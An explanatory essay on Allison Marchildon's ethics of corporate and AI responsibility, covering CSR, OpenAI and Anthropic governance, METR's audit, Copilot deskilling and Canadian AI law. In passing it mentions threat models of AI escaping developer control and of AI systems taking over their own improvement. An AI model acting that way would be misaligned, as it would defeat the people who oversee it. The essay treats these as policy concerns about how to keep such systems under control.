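# Allison Marchildon on who is responsible for the harms of AI

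## Who is Allison Marchildon, and what does responsibility mean in her work?

Allison Marchildon is a professor of applied ethics at the Université de Sherbrooke, in Quebec. Much of her work is about what companies owe to the people whose lives they affect, and who gets to decide that. She later took up the same questions about artificial intelligence, where they are harder to answer. When an AI system harms someone, usually one company has built it, another organisation has put it to use, a professional has relied on its output and a government has allowed all of this. Marchildon's texts bear on what each of them owes, but her view is spread over many publications, often written with co-authors, so stating it in full takes some reconstruction.

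### From fair trade to AI

Allison Marchildon is a full professor and heads the applied ethics programmes in Sherbrooke's Department of Philosophy and Applied Ethics, according to her February 2025 speaker profile, *Allison Marchildon*. She also co-leads the work on ethics, governance and democracy at Obvia, an observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology.

Marchildon's interest in companies long predates her interest in AI. In 2011 she completed a doctoral thesis at the Université du Québec à Montréal whose title translates as "Responsibility and bioengineering: from corporate social responsibility to public problem". Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the idea and practice of companies taking on duties to society beyond making a profit and obeying the law. In her later work she tends to follow the progression in the thesis title, starting with the duties companies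 claim for themselves and ending by asking what say the public had in defining them. She does this in a 2016 article on CSR as a form of corporate power.

She studied this in fair trade, through fieldwork in Guatemala, Ecuador, Peru and France. She looked at the forms of governance that people use to promote fair trade and at whether small producers gain any power from them. A 2019 article on fair trade certifications has the subtitle "entre contrôle et capacitation" (between control and capacity-building). Certification can be used to control growers, but it can also give them the means to act.

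Marchildon, Boine and colleagues (2024) use the same pair of words to organise the remedies they propose for generative AI in *Un an après l’arrivée de ChatGPT*, Obvia's report on the first year of ChatGPT. They assign the function of control to laws and standards, and the function of capacity-building to ethical work and public participation. Marchildon is listed first among eleven authors. The scheme is probably hers, but this is an inference, because they do not cite the 2019 article.

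### Many hands, and two directions of responsibility

Suppose a hospital gives its cancer doctors a program to help with diagnosis. The developer trained it on records that include few patients from some groups, and it misses a tumour in a woman from one of those groups. Obvia's *Status Report on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2025) warns of misdiagnosis from biased tools in oncology, in a section on ethics in health care that Marchildon oversaw with Bryn Williams-Jones and Aliya Affdal.

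Everyone involved contributed to the missed tumour, and each can point to somebody else as responsible. The people who compiled the records did not choose this use for them. The engineers never met the patient. The hospital, as the deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system made by someone else), trusted the vendor's tests. The doctor followed the recommendation of a system that had been right many times before.

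The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to government decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. He rejected both placing all the responsibility on whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and spreading it over the whole group, which leaves no one in particular answerable. Thompson wanted to keep asking what each official had done, what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise.

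Obvia asks who is ethically and legally responsible if the recommendation turns out to be wrong, "the person or the machine?" Marchildon and colleagues had ruled out the machine a year earlier. They write that generative AI is becoming a source of knowledge to which people defer, yet it cannot take on the responsibilities that come with that power. That leaves many people and organisations who could be responsible.

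Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. Backward-looking responsibility means answering for a harm that has already happened, through blame, compensation or punishment. In the hospital example, this covers the inquiry into the missed tumour and the payment to the patient. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to act now to prevent harm or improve conditions, whether or not one is to blame. The developer would test the program on the groups missing from its records, the hospital would keep checking its results, and the health ministry would decide what evidence to require before the next purchase.

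The best-known philosophical defence of forward-looking responsibility comes from Iris Marion Young, who set out a "social connection model" in the 2000s with the clothing industry as her main example. A shopper who buys a shirt from a sweatshop has not wronged the seamstress in a way a court could recognise, and may have broken no norm at all. What Young called the liability model does not hold the shopper responsible, because it isolates the guilty party and so tends to absolve everyone else. Young argued that everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, which they can discharge only by acting together. Each person's share depends partly on their power over the process and the privilege they gain from it. She kept the liability model for direct wrongdoers.

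Neither Thompson nor Young appears in the bibliographies of the two texts that matter most here, the 2024 Obvia report and Marchildon's 2018 chapter on finance (discussed below). Thompson's and Young's distinctions are useful for sorting her claims, but these texts give no reason to call her a follower of either.

The 2024 Obvia report makes both backward-looking and forward-looking claims about responsibility. Marchildon and colleagues want sanctions that can be applied quickly after a company has done damage, since going to court is too slow and cumbersome to be the only route. They also want AI companies to have responsibilities to society in proportion to their power, even before any damage and without any fault. This second demand resembles Young's view, which also ties responsibility to power. But Young thought of forward-looking responsibility as political, so that one may criticise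 people who neglect it but not punish them. Marchildon and colleagues want forward-looking responsibilities to be clear legal obligations for which companies are accountable to the whole of society, meaning that they have an enforceable duty to report on their conduct to others who can judge and sanction it.

Marchildon does cite one theorist of responsibility, the American philosopher Marion Smiley. Smiley's 1992 book *Moral Responsibility and the Boundaries of Community* argues that our judgements of who caused a harm, and who deserves blame for it, already depend on social expectations: what we think people in a given role should do, and whom we count as members of our community. In 2018 Marchildon and André Duhamel edited a multidisciplinary collection on the future of responsibility, *Quels lendemains pour la responsabilité ?*, which includes Smiley's chapter "Moral Responsibility: Social,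 not Metaphysical" (2018). Editors don't always share their contributors' views, so this is better evidence of what interests Marchildon than of what she believes. Still, Smiley's argument fits Marchildon's work. If expectations partly determine who is responsible, it matters a great deal who sets them, and Marchildon keeps making that point about companies.

### Moralising and ethical reflection

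Her most useful general argument here is about investment. It appears in *Finance responsable*, a chapter she wrote with André Lacroix, a colleague in the Sherbrooke department, in a 2018 collection. They examine socially responsible finance, which means choosing investments by social and environmental criteria as well as by return. They define ethics but not responsibility. Ethics, for them, is critical reflection on the values and norms in human action. It includes applying rules, judging particular situations, and considering how a decision affects people.

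They acknowledge that the movement spread. In the United States, the number of funds using environmental, social and governance criteria grew from 500 to 900 between 2011 and 2014, and the assets invested on such criteria grew from $569 billion to $4.3 trillion. Companies began to publish social and environmental reports routinely. But the two authors found little evidence that workers, communities or the environment had benefited. Few studies had examined the question, and the improvements they knew of were isolated. They argue that this is because the movement tried to make the economy moral from within, on the economy's existing terms, and so left ethics subordinate to economics.

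They see several dangers in this. One is that companies and investors will use ethics as an instrument. Managers of a "best in class" fund compare oil companies with each other without considering whether their main activity is acceptable, and a composite score lets good marks in one area make up for bad ones in another. Another danger is moralism, an idea they take from Émilie Hache's work on morality and economics, in which someone decides once and for all what is good and nobody may question it. Blanket exclusion of certain industries can work like this, as can a code of conduct that everyone treats as proof of virtue. The analysts who apply it then have little need for their own judgement.

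Lacroix and Marchildon also worry about arbitrariness. Most of the standards are voluntary, so companies can apply them unevenly and easily free-ride. They trace this problem and moralism to the same cause, though they notice that the two complaints appear to conflict, since one objects to too much control and the other to too little. They seem right about the shared cause, because a voluntary standard can be rigid about what counts as good and still bind nobody.

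The last danger is political. Companies end up choosing which social and environmental responsibilities to take on, and how, and their new standing as good citizens then helps them ask for lighter regulation. The authors cite Marchildon's thesis and a 2014 conference paper of hers here, so this idea, at least, is easy to attribute to her.

They propose instead to move ethical reflection outside the economic sphere and carry it out in two stages. Upstream, before the economic decisions, citizens and public institutions would identify the values at stake in an economic strategy, ask who is taking part in the discussion and who has the information, and work out criteria together. Downstream, investors would learn to do something similar for each choice. They would name the values involved, rank them for that case, think through the likely consequences and compare their reading with that of others.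 They would also have to explain the decision afterwards, and revise it if the consequences were not what they had hoped.

Lacroix and Marchildon acknowledge that financial analysts often lack the time or information for this kind of reflection, and that their employers and funders discourage it, so fixed norms and indicators remain necessary. They also describe the four dangers as only potential. But their proposal is still a sketch. They describe no firm that has tried it, and they don't say who should prevail when deliberation favours one choice and investors want another. They also say little about who is responsible for a bad outcome once many people have reflected together, which is the many-hands problem again.

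The argument reappears six years later in the AI work, in almost the same vocabulary. Marchildon and colleagues urge AI developers to treat ethics as a process instead of a list of principles, and to continue it from the first idea (upstream) to the release into society (downstream). Obvia likewise warns that declaring a desire for "responsible AI" is not enough, and calls for governance that involves health workers and patients in the particular situations where hospitals use AI.

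None of these texts defines responsibility, but one can infer from them that a responsible company has duties in proportion to its power and does not set those duties alone. Marchildon and colleagues come closest to saying this when they write that any responsibility towards society requires that outsiders can help steer and evaluate what a company does. On this view, a company could behave rather well and still fall short because nobody else had a say.

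### The texts on AI, and how to read the main one

Her view of AI rests on these texts, some of which only supply the groundwork:

- 2016 and 2017: two articles that she wrote alone. The earlier one is about CSR and corporate power, the later one about ethical competence, the ability to notice, reason about and act on ethical questions in one's own work.
- 2018: the finance chapter by Lacroix and Marchildon.
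- 2021 and 2023: two talks of her own, one on new technologies at a Sherbrooke symposium on neural interfaces, the other, "Ethics and AI: from Discourse to Practice", at the Canadian AI conference.
- 2023: *L'éthique au cœur de l'IA*, an Obvia publication with eight authors, of whom she is the last.
- January 2024: the 2024 Obvia report, with eleven authors, of whom she is the first.
- 2025: the ethics section of Obvia's status report, for which she shared responsibility with two others.

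She also wrote an ethics questionnaire with colleagues. The two items on AI that she produced alone are both talks. Her written work on AI is joint work, so the phrase "Marchildon argues" calls for some care.

The care matters most with the 2024 Obvia report, the richest of these sources. Its authors come from philosophy, law, management, psychology and bioethics, and the title pages list their posts but not who wrote which chapter, so the citations are the best available clue. The authors cite Marchildon's 2016 and 2017 articles when they warn that companies' talk of ethics and responsibility can create an "illusion of virtue", and her two talks when they describe ethics as a process. These passages apply her earlier thinking to AI, even if someone else wrote them. The legal chapter relies instead on Claire Boine and Céline Castets-Renard, both in law at the University of Ottawa.

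The argument about Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, should be credited to Dave Anctil, a philosophy professor at Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf and one of the eleven authors. The authors object to the name "Copilot" because it suggests a passive tool and an active user, a professional who always stays in command and answers for the result. They think this picture hides how much of the professional's thinking the program will replace. The claim is important for understanding what professional users owe, but the source they give for it is an October 2023 interview with Anctil. Marchildon put her name to the argument, and it may well be her view too.

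The demand that responsibilities match power is harder to trace to one author, because the authors cite none of their own work for it. Although the claim is co-written, Marchildon probably had a large part in it, since it is close to what she had written alone about corporations.

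## Why does she distrust companies that call themselves responsible?

When a company takes on duties that no law imposes, it also gets some say over what those duties are. Marchildon's distrust begins there, and it applies even if the company is honest. In *Corporate responsibility or corporate power?*, Marchildon (2016) disputes the idea that corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the socially acceptable way to deal with the ethical, social and environmental issues that business creates. She argues that CSR involves companies more deeply in defining public problems and choosing the solutions, so it may secure the corporate power that people expected it to counterbalance. She adds that most social actors have a different view of how society should share power and responsibility.

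Sociologists call a condition a "public problem" when people have come to see it as something society must deal with. Joseph Gusfield, one of the sociologists she cites, studied drinking and driving in the United States. Americans mostly blamed road deaths on drinking drivers, though they could have blamed car design, or towns where nobody can get home from a bar without driving. Blaming drivers determined which remedies looked sensible. Gusfield said that some groups "own" a public problem, meaning that they have the authority to define it.

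Marchildon's own evidence comes from empirical work on bio-engineering, the field of her doctoral thesis. In an invented example of how her argument would apply there, a seed company faces protests over a genetically modified crop. It announces a responsibility programme, with safety tests and a consumer hotline, and the discussion turns to whether the tests are good enough. But some of the protesters had objected to patents on seed or to farmers' dependence on one supplier, and the programme leaves out those complaints even if the company runs it honestly.

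Other critics of CSR had gone further. Banerjee (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility*, describes the language of corporate responsibility and citizenship as an ideological movement intended to legitimise and consolidate the power of large corporations. Marchildon is more careful in her abstract. She writes that people see the arrangement as "potentially" securing corporate power, and she makes no claim about what companies intend. Her position is easier to defend, because even a sincere company can crowd out other people's definitions of a problem. Her point about what most social actors think is weaker support, because a majority can be wrong about who should have power. It counts for more if, as Smiley holds, social expectations help to settle who is responsible.

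### The illusion of virtue

Eight years later, Marchildon and her co-authors applied this to AI. They recall that companies in bio-engineering and nanotechnology had resisted the idea of wider social responsibilities twenty years earlier, whereas AI companies accepted it from the start because they understood that they could not sell their products otherwise. They consider this a major change, but they also see a trap in it, which they call an "illusion of virtue".

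When a company talks about ethics, social responsibility and the common good, it gains an aura of morality, which brings it sympathy and even some legitimacy with the public and decision-makers. People then trust the company more and watch it less, so it has more freedom in what it sells and how it behaves, and more leeway with regulators. The talk has therefore become a source of power. The authors find this "particularly" problematic when practice doesn't match the talk, which implies that they would worry somewhat even if it did.

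They blame the business model and the economic system more than the character of anyone in the AI industry. For the mechanism, they rely on her earlier articles and on two decades of research that they mention only in general terms, and they don't measure any of its steps. Companies that sound responsible plausibly win sympathy, but it would take separate evidence to show whether sympathy makes regulators less watchful. The effect could differ between a busy legislator and a campaigner who reads every document a company publishes.

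### OpenAI, in 2023 and since

Marchildon and colleagues' main example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit subsidiary to attract capital. Microsoft later invested about $13 billion and reportedly held 49% of the subsidiary. Marchildon and colleagues doubt that OpenAI could keep to its mission with such a partner. They point out that Microsoft had disbanded its own "ethics and society" team, whose job was to anticipate the effects of new technology, while managers were pressing to release AI products quickly.

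On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being transparent with it. Microsoft's chief executive disapproved and thought the board should have consulted him. Altman soon returned, three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Microsoft gained a seat as a non-voting observer. The authors report that, according to several commentators, the real quarrel was that Altman wanted to reach general AI quickly and the board wanted to go carefully.

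That reading has since become less certain. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the findings of WilmerHale, a law firm it had hired to review the dismissal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders could not check the firm's reasoning, but the commentators' theory had no better evidence.

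Marchildon and colleagues make a stronger case about OpenAI's public promises. Altman said that the company put safety limits on its models that some competitors would not. He defended the early release of ChatGPT by arguing that a laboratory can't foresee everything, so it was better to make mistakes "while the stakes are low". He also invited Congress to regulate AI, provided that regulation did not constrain innovation. Marchildon and colleagues reply with questions that outsiders should be able to answer. Are the safeguards sufficient, or can users easily get round them? Are they really stricter than those of competitors? Does the company disclose enough for others to judge whether the safeguards meet the expectations of the people affected, and whether it applies them? In their view, OpenAI mostly asked for trust. It had also stopped sharing its code openly.

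OpenAI's structure has changed since then. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. That December OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business, but it abandoned the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the arrangement it adopted in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. The Foundation then held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The new structure has no cap on profits, but the attorneys general obtained a commitment that the directors would consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

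This supports part of the 2024 argument. OpenAI's need for capital weakened a limit it had set for itself, and public officials with legal powers preserved the non-profit's control. The 2024 description of Microsoft's "growing power" over OpenAI has held up less well, at least judging by shareholdings and board seats.

### Would a responsible company support a law that costs it money?

Marchildon and colleagues take another criterion from the American political scientist David Vogel. In *The Market for Virtue*, Vogel argues that CSR does some good, but only as far as it is profitable, so it cannot replace regulation. By their account, he holds that a responsible company supports laws to govern its industry even if those laws reduce its profits or slow its growth. They contrast this with the lobbying during the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

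Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a good test, because the same authors had spoken well of it. They contrasted OpenAI's haste with Anthropic's choice not to accelerate the AI race while the risks were so uncertain. (They also listed Anthropic among the developers with serious gaps in transparency.)

Anthropic's early record on legislation is fairly good by Vogel's standard. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for safety and be able to shut them down. Cyprus Mail (2024) reported that after legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic became the first large AI company to back the bill's successor, SB 53. According to KQED, SB 53 would require the biggest developers to disclose their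 safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic (2025) said in its endorsement that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for one.

In October 2026 *Politico* published a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating confidentially in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies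 could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates compared this with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft much weaker. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, but only Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. However, Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of AI systems that automate AI research.

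Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He explained that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's existing proposals in the form of a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it is asking for, and that this bill suggested Anthropic would be content with far too little.

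The draft may pass Vogel's test if the test is taken literally, since evaluations and reports cost money. But a company can also support a mild law because a stricter one is on its way, and the criterion, as Marchildon and colleagues state it, doesn't separate the two cases. Marchildon's 2016 article is more helpful, because it describes the influence companies have over public problems and their solutions. Anthropic was exercising that kind of influence when it proposed which dangers should count, how large they must be and who could act on them. The two ideas are in some tension, because the more energetically a company follows Vogel's advice, the more it shapes the law that will govern it.

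The affair only partly fits the illusion of virtue. Hashim writes that Anthropic has long expected its position as a leading AI company to earn it a say in Washington policy, and by Cimino's account legislators did want its text. But the people who cared most about safety were not lulled. They could attack the draft only because somebody had leaked it, but they did so within days, and Anthropic promised changes.

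Anthropic's chief executive later asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include evaluators embedded in the companies and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. These rules would probably burden Anthropic much more than the leaked draft, although so far they are an outline of principles. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had also delayed some training. A delay is better evidence of responsibility than a declaration, but this one is voluntary and the company can end it.

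### What an outsider was allowed to see

Marchildon and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to evaluate what a company does. Anthropic has partly allowed this with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim (METR, 2026). METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with access to internal data on released and unreleased models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

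They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

The access mattered because Anthropic's public account differed slightly from its private one. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk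 from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close a judgment this was.

The public still can't check the evidence for itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could reveal that redactions existed and whether findings depended on them. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. This may well be true, and it is a safety reason for anyone who thinks the race is already too fast. But a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors for commercial reasons, and the public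 can't tell which reason weighed more.

By the standard of the 2024 Obvia report, this is real progress on OpenAI's conduct in 2023, but still not enough. METR, an outsider, saw internal data and published unwelcome findings. But everyone else must now trust METR's judgement, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. In September, Amodei had conceded a similar point about Anthropic's own safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

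### Can voluntary promises bind a company?

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that public promises give everyone else a standard to hold the company to. Amodei makes a version of this argument, called the "Race to the Top". He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts recruits who tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. This is in tension with the 2024 Obvia report, which praised Anthropic for not accelerating it.

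The legal scholar Elettra Bietti offers a more philosophical defence of ethics in technology. In a 2020 paper, *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, she criticises both firms that use ethical language to avoid regulation and people who conclude from this that ethics is worthless. She argues that both reduce ethics to a tool, when it is also a way of examining what people should do, including whether a given law or policy is good.

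This criticism largely does not apply to Marchildon. She and Lacroix define ethics as critical reflection, much as Bietti does, and the 2024 Obvia report recommends voluntary codes and ethical tools alongside legal controls. Bietti's warning applies more to a careless use of the phrase "illusion of virtue". If a company is judged irresponsible when it stays silent and power-seeking when it talks, no company could do well. The questions about safeguards and disclosure avoid this problem because a company can answer them well or badly.

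There is evidence that promises turn into standards. Anthropic voluntarily published a safety policy for years before SB 53 made such disclosure compulsory. In December 2025 it was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Early in 2026, however, Anthropic loosened that policy. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic had originally promised to stop building models if their capabilities outran its ability to keep them safe. In comments republished by the institute, her colleague Heidy Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Because the promise was in writing, these critics could say precisely what had changed, but they could not use it to prevent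 the change. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy whenever it liked, whereas it needs California's legislature or Congress to release it from SB 53.

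## Who should answer for what when many actors build and use an AI system?

Marchildon and colleagues propose that AI companies' responsibilities to society should be proportionate to their power, and that the law should enforce this rule so that it does not depend on the goodwill of a company's leaders.

The stated purpose is to "counterbalance" corporate power. The authors' reason is close to the usual one for putting checks on a government: anyone who can affect so many people should have to answer to them. They don't base the demand on powerful companies being better placed to prevent harm or profiting most. Their rule explains why a company's voluntary good conduct wouldn't satisfy them even if it created no illusion of virtue. They state the rule only for companies, but they also ask things of deployers, governments, professionals and the public, and most of these demands fit it fairly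 well.

### What each actor owes

The heaviest duties fall on the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build into their own products. A flaw in one of these models can spread to thousands of uses, so the authors want developers to take precautions before release. They also want legal rules specific to foundation models, and external, independent auditors, paid by the developers, to check compliance.

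The authors don't say who would choose the auditor, but that choice could create a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities while collecting fees from the banks that issued them. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

Developers would have to report on their business practices as well as their technology. If something went wrong, an administrative authority could penalise them without waiting for a court. The authors are also concerned about the people who make the models usable, such as the workers in Kenya whom OpenAI engaged to label disturbing material for very low wages.

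Deployers owe their staff clear guidelines and openness about how they use AI. In 2023 many employees were using generative AI without telling their managers, and many employers had no policy. The authors give hiring as an example. A chatbot that interviews applicants may disadvantage those who are older, disabled or not fluent in its language, for reasons unrelated to the job. The developer may never learn of this. The employer chose the tool and its purpose, so the employer is the obvious party to check for this.

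Governments have to pass the laws and give regulators real powers. Marchildon and colleagues want governments to build on Quebec's existing bodies, such as its human rights and consumer protection authorities, and to coordinate federal and provincial rules. They also want continued investment in publicly funded AI, which would make governments less dependent on the companies they are trying to control.

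The demands on professionals are mostly collective, which is sensible because a single accountant can't negotiate with Microsoft. Professional bodies and unions should study the risks before they authorise AI to take over their members' tasks and responsibilities, although AI companies seldom invite them to discuss the matter. The public has the least responsibility. People should stay wary of companies' promises and ask whether the companies' practices match them, and they should get help learning enough to take part in decisions.

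### The professional and the copilot

Microsoft began selling its Copilot assistant to large organisations on 1 November 2023, with a minimum order of 300 licences. Copilot put GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, inside the Office programs that professionals already used.

Marchildon and colleagues object to the name because it implies that the professional is in command and answerable. They think that description fits a calculator better, because a calculator's user controls it and understands the task. A lawyer who has a generative model draft an opinion is relying on it for some of the expertise the client is paying for.

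They argue that delegating work to Copilot makes professionals more productive and so more valuable to employers, which encourages them to delegate more. Professionals also tend to supervise Copilot less. Over time they lose skills that took years to learn, while their employers, under pressure to find quick gains, have little reason to pay for retraining. Yet professionals can't pass responsibility for a costly or dangerous error on to Copilot, even though they check its work less often and are less able to judge it.

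The authors cite no measurements of this decline and concede that the process is still poorly understood. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, has since provided some evidence from medicine. It compares colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and it concerns one narrow skill. But the drop is the kind of loss the Copilot argument predicts, and it appeared within months.

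Such a professional may end up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts stressed pilot error, but automation had left the crew with little practice at this kind of flying, and the instruments confused them.

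Marchildon and colleagues don't cite Elish, and their argument differs slightly. Elish mainly examines how people misplace blame after an accident, while the Copilot argument is about how professionals end up in a position to take the blame before anything goes wrong, partly through their own choices. A lawyer who files a brief without reading it deserves some blame, whatever the marketing promised. But Microsoft and the employer who set the workload also made choices. According to Marchildon and colleagues, Microsoft promoted Copilot without mentioning any study of the risks in sensitive professions. If responsibility follows power, an inquiry should examine these choices as well as the lawyer's.

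### Why nobody can pass responsibility to the machine

Blaming the software would be worse than blaming the professional. Marchildon and colleagues rule it out without giving an argument, but one reason to do so is that software can't compensate a victim or accept a penalty, as a responsible person can. A program can generate an apology, but it owns nothing to pay damages with, and switching it off mainly penalises its owner and users. Blaming it would also take responsibility away from the company that profits from it.

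The Montreal Declaration, a statement of ten principles for responsible AI, reaches the same conclusion. It was drawn up in Quebec with public consultation and published as *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l’intelligence artificielle* (2018). Lyse Langlois, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, helped draft it. Its ninth principle is that AI must not lead people to shed responsibility when someone has to make a decision. The Declaration holds that only humans can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations. Where a decision affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, a human should have the final word, and the decision should be free and informed. The Copilot argument shows why it is hard to keep decisions informed, since a doctor who can no longer read a scan without the software can still sign the diagnosis but is hardly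 making an informed decision.

The Declaration also makes an exception to the principle. If a reliable system harms someone during normal use, it is unreasonable to blame the people who developed or used it. There is a good case for this, because every cancer test misses some tumours and not every miss is somebody's fault. But the Declaration's glossary describes reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%. Taken literally, a tool that is wrong four times in ten might qualify. The drafters almost certainly did not mean this, but they give no stricter threshold. An average success rate can also hide failures concentrated in one group. The cancer program in the earlier hospital example could be reliable overall but keep missing tumours in women from a group that the developer's records barely covered. If the doctor used it normally, the exception could excuse everyone who developed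 or used it.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this sort of situation a "responsibility gap". He assumed that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. Some machines learn from experience, so neither their makers nor their operators can always predict what they will do. When such a machine causes harm, it may not be fair to blame anyone. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up these machines and facing the gap. The Declaration also leaves a gap, since it allows only humans to be responsible but accepts that sometimes no human is at fault.

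Marchildon and colleagues' position suggests a partial answer to Matthias's problem, though they do not discuss it. They accept that nobody can test a general-purpose system in every possible context, and they treat this as a reason for more caution before release. A developer may be unable to foresee a particular error and still know that errors will occur. It can therefore answer for its decision to release the system and for the care it took in testing and monitoring. This narrows the gap, but a developer that did everything properly could still harm someone. The victim would then need compensation that doesn't depend on fault, perhaps from an insurance fund, which Marchildon and colleagues do not propose.

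Agreement on the Declaration's principles doesn't settle who should answer for what, either. For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Bretel (2023) contacted nearly 150 of the Declaration's signatory organisations and interviewed about ten. One wanted the supplier and the user to share responsibility. Another thought designers should be responsible for every consequence of their algorithms, yet its engineers left responsibility to the team's ethicist. A third accepted responsibility for the results of its software but considered its share small, although the software might end up in self-driving cars or medical robots. About ten interviews are too few to generalise from, but these organisations presumably cared more about the subject than most.

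### What the law requires in late 2026

When Marchildon and her co-authors were writing, Canada was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill the government had introduced in June 2022. It would have required the people in charge of "high-impact" systems to reduce the risk of harm and biased results, but it covered only the private sector and let them decide whether their systems were high-impact. In a companion paper published in 2023, the government divided duties roughly by what each party could do. Users have little influence over how a general-purpose system works, so its developer should deal with harmful content. A company that could not monitor a system after designing it would have different duties from the company that ran it. The government did not expect individual employees to answer for the obligations of the whole business.

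Marchildon and colleagues thought the bill too weak because the commissioner it would have created was not independent enough of the industry ministry and had no power to impose sanctions. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. At a committee hearing that November, a member of Parliament said Canada was relying on a voluntary code of conduct (Chambre des communes, *Témoignages*, 2025).

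The government has since taken up narrower measures. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists a national AI strategy, a privacy bill and a bill to keep children under 16 off social media. In November 2026 Canada joined an international declaration on AI safety, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that it lacks means of enforcement. Global News quoted a reply to anyone who trusts the industry's voluntary standards: "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". An attacker killed several people in that British Columbia town in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police, because it judged that the case did not meet the threshold the company itself had set. It is uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack.

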